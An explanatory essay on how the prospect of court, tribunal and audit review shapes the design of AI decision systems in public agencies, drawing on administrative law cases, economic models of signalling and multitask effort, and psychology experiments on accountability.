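# How the Expectation of After-the-Fact Review Shapes the Design of AI Decision Systems

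## What after-the-fact review is and how it could change a decision system

In after-the-fact review, an outside body examines a decision, or the system behind it, after the decision has been made or the system put to use. Courts, appeal tribunals, auditors and accident investigators have long reviewed the decisions of officials, doctors and companies. They now also review AI decision systems, meaning software that, with the people and rules around it, makes or strongly shapes decisions about people or risks. Review can correct a decision that has gone wrong. It may also change how people make decisions in the first place, because they expect an outsider to examine their work. This change is called the anticipatory effect, and it can occur whether or not the review ever happens.

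Suppose a benefits office wants software to handle most claims for disability support. A supplier offers a model trained on past claims, which scores each new claim from 0 to 1 by estimating the probability that the claimant qualifies. The office plans to approve claims above 0.7, refuse claims below 0.3 and send the rest to a caseworker. The alternative is a program that applies written rules, such as an income limit and a list of medical conditions. The model makes fewer mistakes on old claims than the rules do, but nobody in the office can explain why a particular claimant scores 0.28. Claimants can appeal a refusal to a tribunal, but a wrong approval will rarely reach one because the claimant has no reason to complain.

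The office knows all this before it signs a contract. The prospect of appeals could lead it to build a more accurate system. It could also lead the office to write longer refusal letters, approve claims it doubts, or set up the process so that fewer claimants have anything to appeal.

### Five forms of review

Judicial review and merits review come from administrative law, which governs relations between government and citizens. In judicial review, a court checks that a public body acted lawfully and gave adequate reasons, but does not remake the decision. *The Judge Over Your Shoulder* (2022), the UK Government Legal Department's guide for civil servants, lists the main tests as whether the body had the legal power to act, followed a fair procedure, reasoned its way to a reasonable conclusion and respected human rights. In merits review, a tribunal decides the case afresh and can substitute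 its own decision. *What decisions should be subject to merit review?* (1999), by Australia's Administrative Review Council, describes this as "stepping into the shoes" of the original official to find the "correct and preferable" decision, where "correct" means lawful and "preferable" means the best of the lawful options on the facts.

The remaining forms apply equally to companies and public bodies. An audit is a planned examination of a system, or a sample of its decisions, against stated criteria. In litigation for damages, a person who claims that a decision caused harm sues for money. An incident investigation traces a particular accident or failure back to its causes.

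| Form | Who starts it | What the reviewer sees | Standard | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judicial review | A person or group with a sufficient interest in the decision | In the US, mainly the administrative record: the documents and evidence before the agency when it decided. In the UK, documents and witness statements | Lawfulness, fair procedure, adequate reasoning | The court usually sends the decision back; the agency may reach the same result again |
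| Merits review | A person whose interests the decision affects | The original file and often new evidence | The correct and preferable decision | The tribunal changes or replaces the decision |
| Audit | A regulator, a public auditor or the organisation itself | Whatever the terms of access allow: documents, sample cases, test results, sometimes the model | Criteria in a law, a standard or the audit's terms | A report, sometimes public; in some regimes an order or a fine |
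| Litigation for damages | A person who claims harm | Evidence that each side must disclose, and expert testimony | Usually, whether the defendant broke a legal duty and so caused the harm | Payment to the injured person |
| Incident investigation | A public body or the organisation itself, after an accident or failure | Logs, equipment, internal messages, interviews | Often no pass mark, since the aim is to find causes | Findings and recommendations; sometimes action by a regulator |

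These forms of review differ in how much of a system's design they can examine. An appeal tribunal sees one claimant's case. The Administrative Review Council considers merits review unsuitable for rules of general application, and also for decisions that the law requires once certain facts occur, because those leave a tribunal nothing to reconsider (though a claimant can still dispute the facts). A claimant might therefore overturn a refusal while the 0.3 cut-off behind it stays in place for everyone else. UK judicial review is broader, and the Government Legal Department warns officials that claimants can challenge policies, guidance, procedures and delays as well as individual decisions.

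The form of review also affects how much a good explanation protects a decision. A court that checks only lawfulness and reasoning may have to let a doubtful decision stand if the explanation is sound, whereas a tribunal that decides afresh can replace a wrong decision however well the office explained it.

### Why US agencies need their reasons in advance

Federal agencies in the United States have an incentive to prepare for judicial review before they make a decision, because they must explain the decision and may not improve the explanation later.

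The best-known statement of the duty to explain is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm Mut. Auto. Ins. Co.* (1983). In 1977 regulators had ordered carmakers to phase in either airbags or automatic seatbelts, assuming that 60% of new cars would have airbags. By 1981 carmakers were planning automatic belts for about 99% of cars, and owners would be able to detach most of those belts and leave them off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration decided that the requirement, which would cost about $1 billion, might bring little benefit, and withdrew it. The Court held the withdrawal arbitrary because the agency's argument applied only to the belts, and the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone.

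The Court held that an agency "must examine the relevant data and articulate a satisfactory explanation for its ...". An agency normally fails this test if it relies on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, ignores an important aspect of the problem, contradicts its own evidence, or reaches a conclusion too implausible to be explained by expertise or a difference of view. Judges may not substitute their own judgment for the agency's.

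Lawyers call this hard look review. *A Costly Signaling Theory of Hard Look Review* (Stephenson, 2006) recounts that the phrase originally described the hard look an agency should take at a problem, and only later the court's look at the agency. The original sense is close to the anticipatory effect. The paper also reports that critics doubt generalist judges can assess technical explanations at all, and that review would be "meaningless theater" if they can't. Stephenson responds by treating a costly explanation as a signal of how much the agency values its policy.

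Under an older test, agencies had much less reason to prepare. Pierce (2026), in *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making*, describes a 1935 case in which the Court upheld an agency's action solely because its lawyer could suggest a plausible justification. Under that test, an agency could act first and have its lawyer supply the reasons later. Pierce finds that Supreme Court opinions from 2024 and 2025 still recognize the stricter duty. But he warns that the present Court could weaken it, because the duty is hard to find in the text of the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute on which it mainly rests. Agencies would then presumably have less incentive to analyse early.

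The ban on later reasons goes back to the U.S. Supreme Court's *SEC v. Chenery Corp* (1943). The managers of a utility holding company had bought its preferred stock while the Securities and Exchange Commission was considering plans to reorganise the company. The Commission approved a plan that denied them the terms other holders received, citing principles of fairness from court decisions. The Court held that those principles did not support the order. The Commission might have justified the order under its own statutory powers, but it had not made the necessary findings, and the judges would not make them for it. An appeals court can uphold a lower court that reached the right result for the wrong reason, but the Court would not do this for the Commission because Congress had given it the policy judgment.

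Justice Frankfurter wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court that the Commission did not have to explain itself with "artistic refinement", as long as the record disclosed grounds that could sustain the order. The Commission later reached the same result with new reasoning, and the Court upheld that result in 1947.

A post hoc rationalization is a reason offered for a decision only after it was made, in place of or in addition to the reason given at the time. In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court restated the ban on defending an agency's decision with such reasons. In 2017 the department had ended DACA, a programme that protected from deportation people who came to the country as children. The acting secretary's one reason was that the programme was illegal. Nine months later, after three courts had found flaws in that explanation,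 her successor added policy reasons. The Court refused to consider them because the department had chosen to defend its old decision instead of making a new one. The government objected that a new decision would be "an idle and useless formality", and Justice Kavanaugh argued in a partial dissent that the ban should apply only to reasons offered by lawyers in court. The majority replied that "the problem is the timing, not the speaker". If agencies could add reasons late, their opponents would have to keep responding to new justifications for the same decision.

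If such a rule governs the benefits office, it may be too late for engineers to work out an explanation of the 0.28 score after the refusal is challenged. The office needs to have its reason, and a log of what the system did, when it makes the refusal.

The reason an agency records may not be its real one. Seidenfeld (2012), in *The Irrelevance of Politics for Arbitrary and Capricious Review*, argues that courts review justifications, not motives. A president may want a rule in order to reward supporters, and the rule can still survive if the agency can defend it as good policy. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted most of this in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), but set a limit. The Secretary of Commerce had justified adding a citizenship question to the census by citing a Justice Department request for data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The evidence, which included more than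 12,000 pages of internal material, showed that he had started on the question about a week into his tenure and that his staff had looked for an agency willing to request it. The Court concluded that the stated reason seemed "contrived" and sent the matter back. Courts rarely see so much internal material, so an agency with a respectable reason and a different motive will usually pass review. Fuller written reasons are therefore weak evidence that anticipating review leads to better decisions.

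### Correcting one decision and changing the others

When a tribunal overturns a refusal to pay, one claimant gets the money, but review is now also expected to improve agency decisions more generally. Pearson's *The Impact of External Administrative Law Review* traces this change in Australia. In 1971, the Kerr Committee wanted tribunals mainly to redress individual grievances. By 1995, the Administrative Review Council listed better and more consistent agency decisions among the system's four objectives.

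An agency can pursue that aim by learning from the cases it loses. Services Australia, which administers benefits, promises in its *Statement of Commitment learning from merits review* a legal review of every decision that the tribunal changes. Such learning happens after a review, but the anticipatory effect should appear even in a system that no tribunal has yet examined and in refusals that nobody appeals.

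Many people who work with judicial review in Britain believe that the prospect of review improves decisions. The UK Government's *Summary of government submissions to the IRAL* (the Independent Review of Administrative Law) reports that even departments, which have to defend the claims, agreed that judicial review can improve decisions. The Institute for Government, a think tank, argued that the prospect of review often makes decision-making in Whitehall more effective, as Local Government Lawyer reported in *Government needs to improve the process by which ministers take legal advice*. The law firm Browne Jacobson (2020), an interested party, wrote that the prospect makes public bodies weigh considerations on both sides and keep an accurate record of their reasons. These are separate effects, since a body could easily keep the record without weighing both sides. All of this is testimony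 from experience, with no comparison group. Fleming's *Administrative Review and the "Normative" Goal* questioned similar claims about tribunals' influence on agencies in Australia.

### Four responses and how to tell them apart

Suppose reviewers overturned 40 of every 100 refusals they examined before an office adopted its new system, and 20 of every 100 afterward. Four quite different responses to expected review could produce this apparent improvement.

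The office may be making better decisions. To check, an independent panel could decide a random sample of claims again without knowing what the office decided. If decisions have improved, the panel should disagree with the office less often than before. The sample must include approvals and unappealed refusals, because people who appeal are not typical claimants.

Or the office may have turned to defensive documentation, meaning records that help a decision survive review without changing it. Refusal letters grow longer and cite more evidence, but if researchers put the same old claims through the old and new procedures, the outcomes match. The rate at which decisions survive review should also rise more in courts that check the reasoning than in tribunals that decide the claim afresh.

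A decision is defensive when the decision-maker chooses the option that is safer to defend over one they think is better. Here the safe option is to approve doubtful claims. Outcomes shift towards decisions that nobody will challenge, while the panel finds at least as many errors as before, with a larger share of them among the approvals. Confidential interviews help to identify defensive decisions, because the definition depends on what the decision-maker believed.

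Avoidance means the office acts so that review does not apply, does not happen or sets no precedent. It might concede every strong appeal before the hearing, so that the tribunal hears only weak ones. It might relabel refusals as "incomplete applications", if those carry no right of appeal. Researchers would then see fewer appealable decisions or fewer completed hearings, but the panel would not find correspondingly fewer errors.

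An office can combine these responses, even in a single measure. The Government Legal Department reprints a Scottish checklist of 24 questions for officials, 20 of which come before the decision is final. They cover legal powers, relevant factors, consultation, bias and proportionality. An official who works through them may discover something that changes the decision, or may simply note on the file that she considered them. The department offers its guidance both to improve decisions and to reduce the risk of challenge.

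### What a designer can change

The benefits office first chooses a model. If it expects to have to explain refusals, it may prefer the written rules to the more accurate score. This helps claimants if the rules let them and the staff catch mistakes, but hurts them if the office has given up accuracy only to make its decisions easier to defend. Expecting review can also improve or worsen the choice of inputs. The office might drop a claimant's postcode because it has no bearing on entitlement, or drop a useful medical variable because it would look bad in court.

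Thresholds are easier to reason about. Suppose the office lowers the cut-off for automatic refusal from 0.3 to 0.1 and sends the claims in between to caseworkers. If the scores are accurate, between 10% and 30% of those claimants qualify and would have been wrongly refused under the old cut-off. The change is an improvement if caseworkers can identify the claimants who qualify, but if caseworkers approve everyone in the band to prevent appeals, most of the approvals are wrong.

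Expecting a review can also improve or weaken testing before launch. The office may look for errors in every group of claimants and fix what it finds, or it may test only what an auditor is likely to check. It may even skip a test because a court could later read the bad result. The office also chooses how much to record, from only the outcome to the inputs and reasons behind each refusal.

An office can give caseworkers the time, information and authority to overrule the score, or it can have them confirm refusals at a rate of one a minute, just so that it can tell a court that a person decided.

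The office can also choose not to automate some or all of the process. It might automate approvals, which few people contest, and leave every refusal to a caseworker. It might keep the whole process manual because nobody could explain the model to a tribunal. Whether this leaves claimants better off depends on how often caseworkers make mistakes compared with the model. A tribunal hearing one person's appeal has little reason to compare their error rates.

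## What economic models predict a reviewed decision-maker will do

In economists' simple models of expected review, a decision-maker weighs the drawbacks of each option against a reviewer's likely response. The most relevant models concern US agencies whose rules a court or a White House office can block, and employers who pay for results they can only partly measure. The same logic applies to an office deploying software if it wants its system to survive review and has limited staff time to spend on it.

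### An expensive explanation as a signal

In his signalling theory of hard look review, Stephenson assumes that judges understand nothing in an agency's technical file and that agency lawyers can write a plausible justification for any decision. He argues that a good file is still useful because it takes a great deal of staff time to produce. An agency will not put that much work into defending a rule it hardly values, so a judge who sees the work can infer that the agency values the rule, even without following the argument. Economists have explained some advertising in the same way. An expensive campaign is profitable only if customers come back, so the spending gives them a reason to trust the product.

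Stephenson illustrates this with a workplace safety rule. The agency knows how many lives the rule would save each year, but the court knows only that the number is between 0 and 20, with every number equally likely. The agency considers the rule worthwhile above 12 lives, but the court wants 18. If the agency issues the rule, the court can exclude numbers below 12, but the average of those that remain is 16, which is still too low. Now suppose the agency also submits a file, and preparing it takes resources that the agency values as much as saving four lives. The agency would do this only if the rule saved at least 16 lives, so the average rises to 18 and the court upholds the rule.

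A simpler example has only two kinds of agency, each of which wants to deploy a decision system. Deployment is worth 10 staff-months of work to an agency with a strong case, whose system works well, and 4 to an agency with a weak case. Preparing a file that satisfies the court takes 6 staff-months. The agency with the strong case gains 4 by filing, while the agency with the weak case would lose 2, so it doesn't file. The court can then approve every acceptable file it receives, even if no judge understands it. The same happens whenever the file takes between 4 and 10 staff-months. If it takes less than 4, both agencies file, and if it takes more than 10, neither does.

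The result requires that the agency and the court want broadly similar things, so that a policy the agency values highly is more likely to be one the court would accept if it knew the facts. It also requires that the court can tell roughly how many resources the agency put into a file.

The benefits office might violate the first assumption. If it values its model at 10 because the model replaces dozens of caseworkers, an expensive file shows only how much it wants to save on salaries. Stephenson considers a similar objection about agencies that serve an industry or a political ally. He replies that the signal becomes noisier but still informs the court as long as the agency shares some of the court's goals. The signal fails if the agency cares only about things the court considers irrelevant.

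Stephenson thinks judges need only a rough idea of how much effort went into a file, since they can distinguish one that took dozens of skilled people thousands of hours from one that a few interns put together in two days. He also considers the objection that an impressive file might take an agency too little effort to work as a signal. In 2006 he could answer that most scholars believed otherwise, and he left the question to empirical research.

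Stephenson concedes that judges and officials do not describe their work in these terms, though some judges come close. In 1983 the Supreme Court upheld a nuclear power rule after remarking that the "sheer volume of proceedings" was impressive. Stephenson suggests that judges may respond to visible effort by intuition, much as a street trader understands costs without studying economics.

### When language models write the file

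Suppose a language model cuts the cost of producing an acceptable file from 6 to 1. An agency with a strong case now gains 9 by filing and one with a weak case gains 3, so both file. If half of all agencies have weak cases, half of the acceptable files come from weak cases, and the court learns nothing from a file about which kind it has. It can approve every system and let the weak ones through, or reject every system and lose the strong ones.

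Stephenson's theory suggests how courts might respond. An agency that gets better at writing files benefits only until the court notices, and must then write more impressive files to show the same commitment. In this example, the court might demand five times as much material. If cost rises in proportion to length, the file would cost an agency using a machine 5, and it would again give up when its case is weak. But an agency that still writes by hand would have to spend 30, and would give up even when its case is strong. A judge cannot easily tell from the pages which agency used a machine, and agencies have a reason not to mention it. A language model's costs may also barely rise with length, while judges and opponents still have to deal with every extra page.

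*Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?* (Pasquale, 2025) discusses a plan by Nevada's employment department to use a Google AI service for rulings on unemployment benefits. The department expects this to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes. The software would read the hearing transcript and the evidence, then recommend an outcome with supporting analysis. A human referee would sign or revise the ruling. Pasquale fears that referees will sign whatever they receive to raise their measured output. A court might then be unable to correct a mistake, since it may not substitute its own judgment for the referee's.

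Pasquale wants courts to insist that a responsible person has actually thought about the case. He relies on *Tickner v Chapman*, an Australian case about land that Aboriginal women held sacred. A minister had to consider representations about the land but had read only a summary. The judges held that he had to know what the representations said and form his own view of them.

Pasquale is concerned with the legitimacy of the decision, but a duty to think would also restore some of the effort needed to produce the file, because nobody can much reduce the time and attention an official needs to think through a case. Such a duty would be hard to enforce, since a ruling that a referee reasoned through may look identical to one that a referee merely signed. Pasquale reports that Adam Samaha, a law professor, has doubts about "thoughtfulness audits" that would check for this, because rubber-stamping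 is hard to define and verify, random checks cost money, and the people who call for them often lack the power to impose them. Samaha also thinks that rubber-stamping can sometimes be a reasonable way for overworked officials to reach decent decisions.

A more promising substitute is evidence that takes more effort to produce when the case is weak. Stephenson analyses a version in which an agency that has not done its research can still fake a good file, but must work harder than an agency that has done the research and can produce a real one. He calls this extra effort an "ignorance tax".

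Test results could work in the same way. Suppose the court asks how the system performs on 1,000 old claims that an outside body has selected and kept secret. An agency with a strong case, whose system works well, pays 2 to run the test and passes. An agency with a weak case would have to spend 7 on repairing or rigging its system to pass. The strong agency gains 8 and files, while the weak one would lose 3 and gives up. The strong agency is also better off than when it had to spend 6 on a file.

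This works only if a result is hard to fake. Suppose a weak system has a 10% chance of passing by luck. An agency that can draw 20 fresh samples and report only the best result has an 88% chance of passing at least once, and the extra runs may take almost no effort. An outsider therefore has to hold the test claims or keep a record of every run.

### Effort the reviewer can see and effort it cannot

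In the signalling model, writing the file does not affect the quality of the decision. In a real office, the same people may write the file and check the system, so spending more time on one leaves less time for the other.

Suppose the benefits office has ten staff-days left before launch. Its system decides 20 of every 100 claims wrongly, and the office estimates a 70% risk that a reviewer will reverse its decision to use the system. A day of documentation cuts that risk by 5 percentage points without making the system more accurate. A day of testing removes one wrong decision per 100 claims, but it cuts the risk by only 2 points because the reviewer sees little of the testing. If the office cares only about avoiding a reversal, it gives all ten days to documentation.

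If the reviewer instead re-decides a random sample of claims and counts the mistakes, a day of testing becomes worth 6 points. A day of documentation is still worth 5, so all ten days move to testing.

| Days of documentation | Days of testing | Wrong decisions per 100 claims | Risk of reversal if the reviewer reads the file | Risk of reversal if the reviewer measures errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
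| 10 | 0 | 20 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 35% | 15% |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 50% | 10% |

Errors fall by half, although the office cares no more about claimants than it did before.

The office switches completely because each day is worth as much as the last. If documentation had diminishing returns, the office reviewed on its file would document until another day was worth less than 2 points, then spend the remaining days on testing. An office that cares about accuracy may also test without any pressure. If it dislikes one wrong decision per 100 as much as 3 points of risk, a day of testing is worth 5 points to it, the same as a day of documentation.

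*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models the general problem for employers. One of its examples is paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Critics of such schemes expect teachers to drill the basic skills tested and neglect creative thinking and writing.

In some cases it is best to offer no bonus. A homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time, but not whether he takes care. For a fixed fee, the builder is willing to do a certain amount of work and will divide it as the homeowner asks. If he is offered a bonus for finishing on time, he puts all his attention into speed. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that a job done without any care is worth nothing, so the homeowner does better without the bonus. By the same reasoning, penalties for poor documentation can do harm if they draw staff away from testing they would otherwise have done.

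Measuring errors helps only if the measurement is fairly precise. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, when tasks do not compete for time, the best rate of reward is *B* / (1 + *rCσ²*), where *B* is the value of a little more effort, *r* is the worker's dislike of risk, *C* is how steeply the burden of effort rises, and *σ²* is the variance of the measurement error. The reward should therefore be weaker when the measurement is noisier. If a reviewer checks 100 claims from a system with a 20% error rate, the standard error is 4 percentage points, so the reviewer could easily miss the effect of a single day's testing. With 2,500 claims, the standard error falls to 0.8 points.

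Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend giving easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. The benefits office could protect its testing by assigning it to people who have no part in writing the file.

Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson (2007), in *Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight*, apply the idea to agencies. In their model, the overseer sees only some of the agency's effort and can only accept or reject the resulting rule. The agency wants good rules for their own sake but finds effort burdensome. It therefore adds invisible effort until the gain in quality from a little more equals the added burden, or *f*<sub>U</sub> = *c*′(*a*<sub>O</sub> + *a*<sub>U</sub>), where *a*<sub>O</sub> is visible effort, *a*<sub>U</sub> is invisible effort, *f*<sub>U</sub> is that gain, and *c*′ is the burden of a little more effort of either kind. When the overseer demands more visible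 effort, staff become busier and each further hour is more burdensome, so the agency cuts invisible effort.

An agency under such pressure could have produced a better rule in the same number of hours by dividing them differently. The rule is still better than it would have been without the overseer, because the agency works more hours in total. But the pressure also prevents some rules that both sides would have accepted if the agency had used a more efficient mix of effort. The agency never produces these rules because proving their worth through visible work alone would take too much effort.

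Review improves quality only if the visible work is of some use. In the ten-day example, the office cannot add hours and documentation removes no errors, so pressure to document makes the system worse. The overseer in Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson's model would realise this and stop rewarding documentation. A US court is less free to do so, because *State Farm* requires it to look for a satisfactory explanation.

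The prediction can also reverse. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson acknowledge that invisible effort would rise if visible effort made it much more productive. A decision log might make testing more productive by showing engineers where the system goes wrong. In that case, demanding logs would lead to more testing.

In this model, an agency is sometimes better off, and never worse off, if the overseer can see all its effort, because it can then win approval with the most efficient mix. Agencies so placed have no reason to hide their work to avoid further demands. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson therefore favour more expert overseers and easier disclosure over compulsory disclosure. But their model leaves out embarrassing findings. An office with a bad test result that a claimant's lawyer could use has a reason to keep it quiet, and compulsion may be the only way to get it disclosed.

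Whether a stricter overseer benefits the public depends on what is wrong with the agency. If the agency shares the public's aims but avoids hard work, an overseer who is more sceptical than the public improves the agency's rules, unless the overseer is so sceptical that the agency stops making them. If the agency wants rules the public does not want and its staff have other useful work to do, making it work harder on those rules wastes public money, and the public would do better to leave the agency alone or forbid the rules.

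### Reviewers who cannot follow the agency

Both the signalling model and the visible-effort model assume a reviewer who cannot fully judge the agency's work. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that this problem has shaped US administrative law since 1887, when Congress created an expert commission to regulate the railways. New technology forces government to become more expert, which makes it harder for courts, Congress and the public to understand what government is doing. Caputo calls this the "capability-accountability trap". Courts responded by checking what they could follow, such as records, reasons and procedures. Agencies had an incentive to invest in "review-proof paper trails" rather than in better decisions.

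Caputo cites a recent revision of the US air quality standard for fine particles. Changing one number took three years, and the agency had to process 700,000 comments and write a 200-page preamble, although the statute requires a "concise general statement". He treats such delay, cost and defensive documentation as a tax that accumulated procedure imposes on government. The case fits the visible-effort model, but it cannot show how much of the work was wasted. The number affects air quality across the country, so some of that time may have gone into analysis that was warranted.

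Caputo thinks AI could help by making agencies' work easier to understand. Courts could use an AI system to query a long record, find the assumptions behind a conclusion and test them against the evidence. He believes current technology could support a basic version, given testing and legal safeguards. He also proposes that courts defer to agencies that have audited their AI systems against set standards. A rule like this would raise the value of a day of testing, the same change that made the office switch in the ten-day example.

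Part of the models' premise would no longer hold for reviewers with AI tools. An AI system could find a contradiction on page 9,000 of a record or repeat a calculation, so the record's length and polish would matter less. Reviewers would see more of the agency's analysis, and the agency would have less reason to neglect it. But the agency compiles the record, and an AI system that only reads it cannot count the errors in claims that nobody tested or discover a bad result that the agency left out. The reviewer would need access to the decision system itself or to a sample of the original cases to do that.

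The agency could also run its draft through an AI system similar to the court's and revise the wording until no objections remain, without changing the decision. This is easy with an explanation but much harder with test data that an outsider holds. A judge who could not evaluate the agency's analysis may also struggle to evaluate an AI system's criticism of it, especially if each side brings its own system to court.

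Caputo speculates that better methods for examining the inner workings of AI systems might eventually let a court verify that a system relied only on considerations the law allows. The visible-effort model would then no longer apply to the system's reasoning, though it would still apply to the people who chose and tested the system. He also thinks that trade-offs between values, such as drug safety against earlier access for patients, need a democratic decision even if reviewers understand all the facts.

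### What the models cannot establish without data

The numbers in the worked examples are invented, and the conclusions depend on them. The office spends all its time on documentation if a day of testing cuts the risk of reversal by 4.9 points, but all its time on testing if the cut is 5.1 points. Theory alone is not enough to determine which case applies to a real office, how closely an agency's aims match a court's, or how much an agency cares about errors that no reviewer will see.

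Holmstrom and Milgrom cite some supporting evidence from business, where electronics firms tended to use their own sales staff instead of independent agents when individual sales were hard to measure. On agencies under review, Stephenson says he has not tested his theory, and Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson derive their results without data.

Court statistics are a poor test of how much review changes agency behaviour. In both models, an agency that knows what the court wants never issues a rule that the court would strike down. The rules that agencies abandon because of review do not appear in the statistics, so a harsh court could reverse as few decisions as a lenient one even if it has changed agency behaviour far more. Stephenson attributes actual reversals to agencies misjudging the court, or to courts misjudging how much effort an agency put into a file.

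Thick files are also ambiguous, since an agency might produce one to signal commitment, to hide thin testing or to report a thorough analysis. But Stephenson offers predictions that could distinguish his theory from the ordinary view that judges learn from what files contain. If he is right, agencies with more expertise should sometimes succeed with thinner files, and an agency that gets better at writing files should produce more impressive ones without winning more often in the long run. On the ordinary view, that agency could spend less on files of the same quality.

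Researchers could test this as language models spread through government. Caputo notes that US agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory. Researchers would need to know which agencies use AI to write their files and when each one started.

To test the visible-effort model, researchers would have to observe work that the reviewer does not see. They could use staff time records and internal test results, or have an independent panel recount the errors. They would also need similar offices that face different kinds of review, or a change in review that the offices did not choose. Studies of public purchasing audits in Chile have come closer to such a test than studies of judicial review of agency rules.

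## Laboratory experiments on people who expect to justify their decisions

In the economic models, an office divides its hours between testing and paperwork by weighing what each is worth, but the models leave out whether expecting review changes how well its staff think. Psychologists have studied this question since the 1970s by telling some participants, but not others, that they will have to explain their judgments. They call this expectation "accountability." Because they assign it at random, they can separate its effect from other differences between people who face review and people who do not.

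### Three ways to prepare for an audience

In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 participants for their views on affirmative action quotas, university tuition fees, a freeze on nuclear weapons and capital punishment. Some answered anonymously. The rest expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a recorded conversation. Of these, some knew nothing about that person's politics, some knew the person was consistently liberal, and some knew the person was consistently conservative. Half of each group wrote down their thoughts before marking their positions on a set of scales, and the other half marked their positions first. Participants were randomly assigned to the eight resulting conditions.

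Two coders scored the written thoughts for "integrative complexity" on a scale from 1 to 7, regardless of which side a participant took. A participant who wrote only that capital punishment is barbaric scored 1. One who thought some crimes deserved death but worried about executing an innocent person scored 3, and one who also worked out when each concern should prevail scored 5.

| Expected audience | Complexity, thoughts written first | Complexity, position taken first | Liberalism of position (1 to 7), thoughts written first |
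|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 |
| Unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 |

Among people who wrote down their thoughts before stating a position, those facing a listener with unknown views wrote the most complex thoughts. People who cannot guess what the listener wants to hear look for objections that critics on either side might raise, which Tetlock and colleagues call preemptive self-criticism. People who knew the listener's politics mostly moved their stated positions towards the listener's.

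Once people had taken a position, accountability had the opposite effect. Those who expected a conversation wrote simpler thoughts than the anonymous group because they were collecting reasons why they were right, which is called defensive bolstering. Taking a position did not cause this by itself, since the anonymous group's thoughts were about equally complex whether people took a position before or after writing them.

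People shifted their stated views towards the listener's only if they had written down their thoughts first. Tetlock and colleagues had expected people to conform as a lazy shortcut, whether or not they had time to think, but concluded that those who shifted had tried to see the issue as the listener would. Some of the shift was probably still for show, because it shrank but did not disappear when the researchers controlled for what people had written in private.

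The effects were modest. Even the most self-critical group had an average complexity score of about 2, below the score for clearly recognising two sides of an issue. More complex thinking is also not necessarily more accurate, and questions such as capital punishment have no agreed answers against which to measure accuracy.

### When the expectation helps and when it hurts

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the research and set out demanding conditions under which accountability improves thinking. Before forming an opinion, people must learn that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they do not know. The audience should be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care more about accuracy and sound reasoning than about any particular conclusion. Even then, accountability mainly corrects mistakes that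 come from inattention, and it cannot make up for a lack of statistical training.

Tetlock later told Government Executive (2017) that "most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice". He added that for accountability to help, people need to respect the audience and feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done.

An appeal tribunal meets some of these conditions for the benefits office. It has legal authority, knows the subject, and should care about the right answer. But its views become easier to predict with every ruling it publishes. When the tribunal is new, the office has to anticipate many objections. After a hundred rulings, the office can design for what the tribunal is known to accept. That helps claimants if the tribunal is right about the law and the facts, but it gives the office little reason to look for errors the tribunal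 has never noticed.

Accountability can improve accuracy. Tetlock and Kim (1987) asked people to predict how others had answered a personality test, and those who expected to justify their predictions were more accurate and had more realistic confidence in their predictions.

Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, found that the same thoroughness can make judgment worse. They asked 160 students to predict the grade average of a student called Robert, who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. The typical average was 3.0. When participants knew only the study hours, their predictions differed from that average by 0.62 points if they were accountable and 0.58 if they were not. Other participants also read details that students in a pretest had judged useless, such as that Robert was cheerful and played tennis a few times a month. Their predictions differed from the average by 0.11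 points if they were accountable and 0.32 if they were not. Among accountable participants, the irrelevant details had reduced the effect of the useful fact, Robert's study hours, by more than four-fifths.

Accountable participants tried hard to find meaning in irrelevant details. One decided that Robert's cheerfulness was a sign of superficiality, and therefore of poor grades. Accountable participants also responded more strongly to extra information that was useful, so they were using more of all the information without getting better at telling which of it mattered. The same pattern appeared when participants judged how likely a therapy patient was to be a child abuser. These results call for some caution because accountable participants expected an interview about the types of information people use, which may have encouraged them to use all of it.

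The benefits office could make a similar mistake. If it fears being accused of ignoring something, it has a reason to add weak inputs to its model or to make caseworkers discuss every document in a file. A caseworker who has a reliable medical report and nine uninformative letters may then give the report too little weight.

### Judging the method or the result

Under process accountability, a reviewer judges how people reached a decision, while under outcome accountability, the reviewer judges how it turned out. Judicial review mostly concerns process. A reviewer who re-decides a sample of claims and counts the errors applies outcome accountability.

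Early experiments favoured process accountability. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) asked people to judge the attitudes of others. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reports that those who answered for their process gave better-calibrated probabilities, meaning that events they called 70% likely happened closer to 70% of the time. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates thought that outcome accountability gives people a motive to do well but no guidance. However, Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and Helversen (2017) note that process accountability led participants to consider more irrelevant cues as well as more relevant ones, much as in the predictions about Robert.

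The advantage of process accountability also depends on the task. In *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) ran three studies in which people combined several cues into one judgment. Process accountability did better than outcome accountability when each cue contributed separately, but not when the meaning of one cue depended on the others. Hoffmann and colleagues reported a null result in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use*.

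Patil and colleagues point out that process accountability in the laboratory is unusual because participants seldom know what the evaluator considers a good process, so they look for reasons that anyone might accept. Staff in a real agency usually have a manual and can follow it even where it is bad. The experiments may also have shown more respect to participants who were accountable for their process, because researchers often promised them an interview about their thinking, while some participants who were accountable for outcomes got only a bonus for correct answers.

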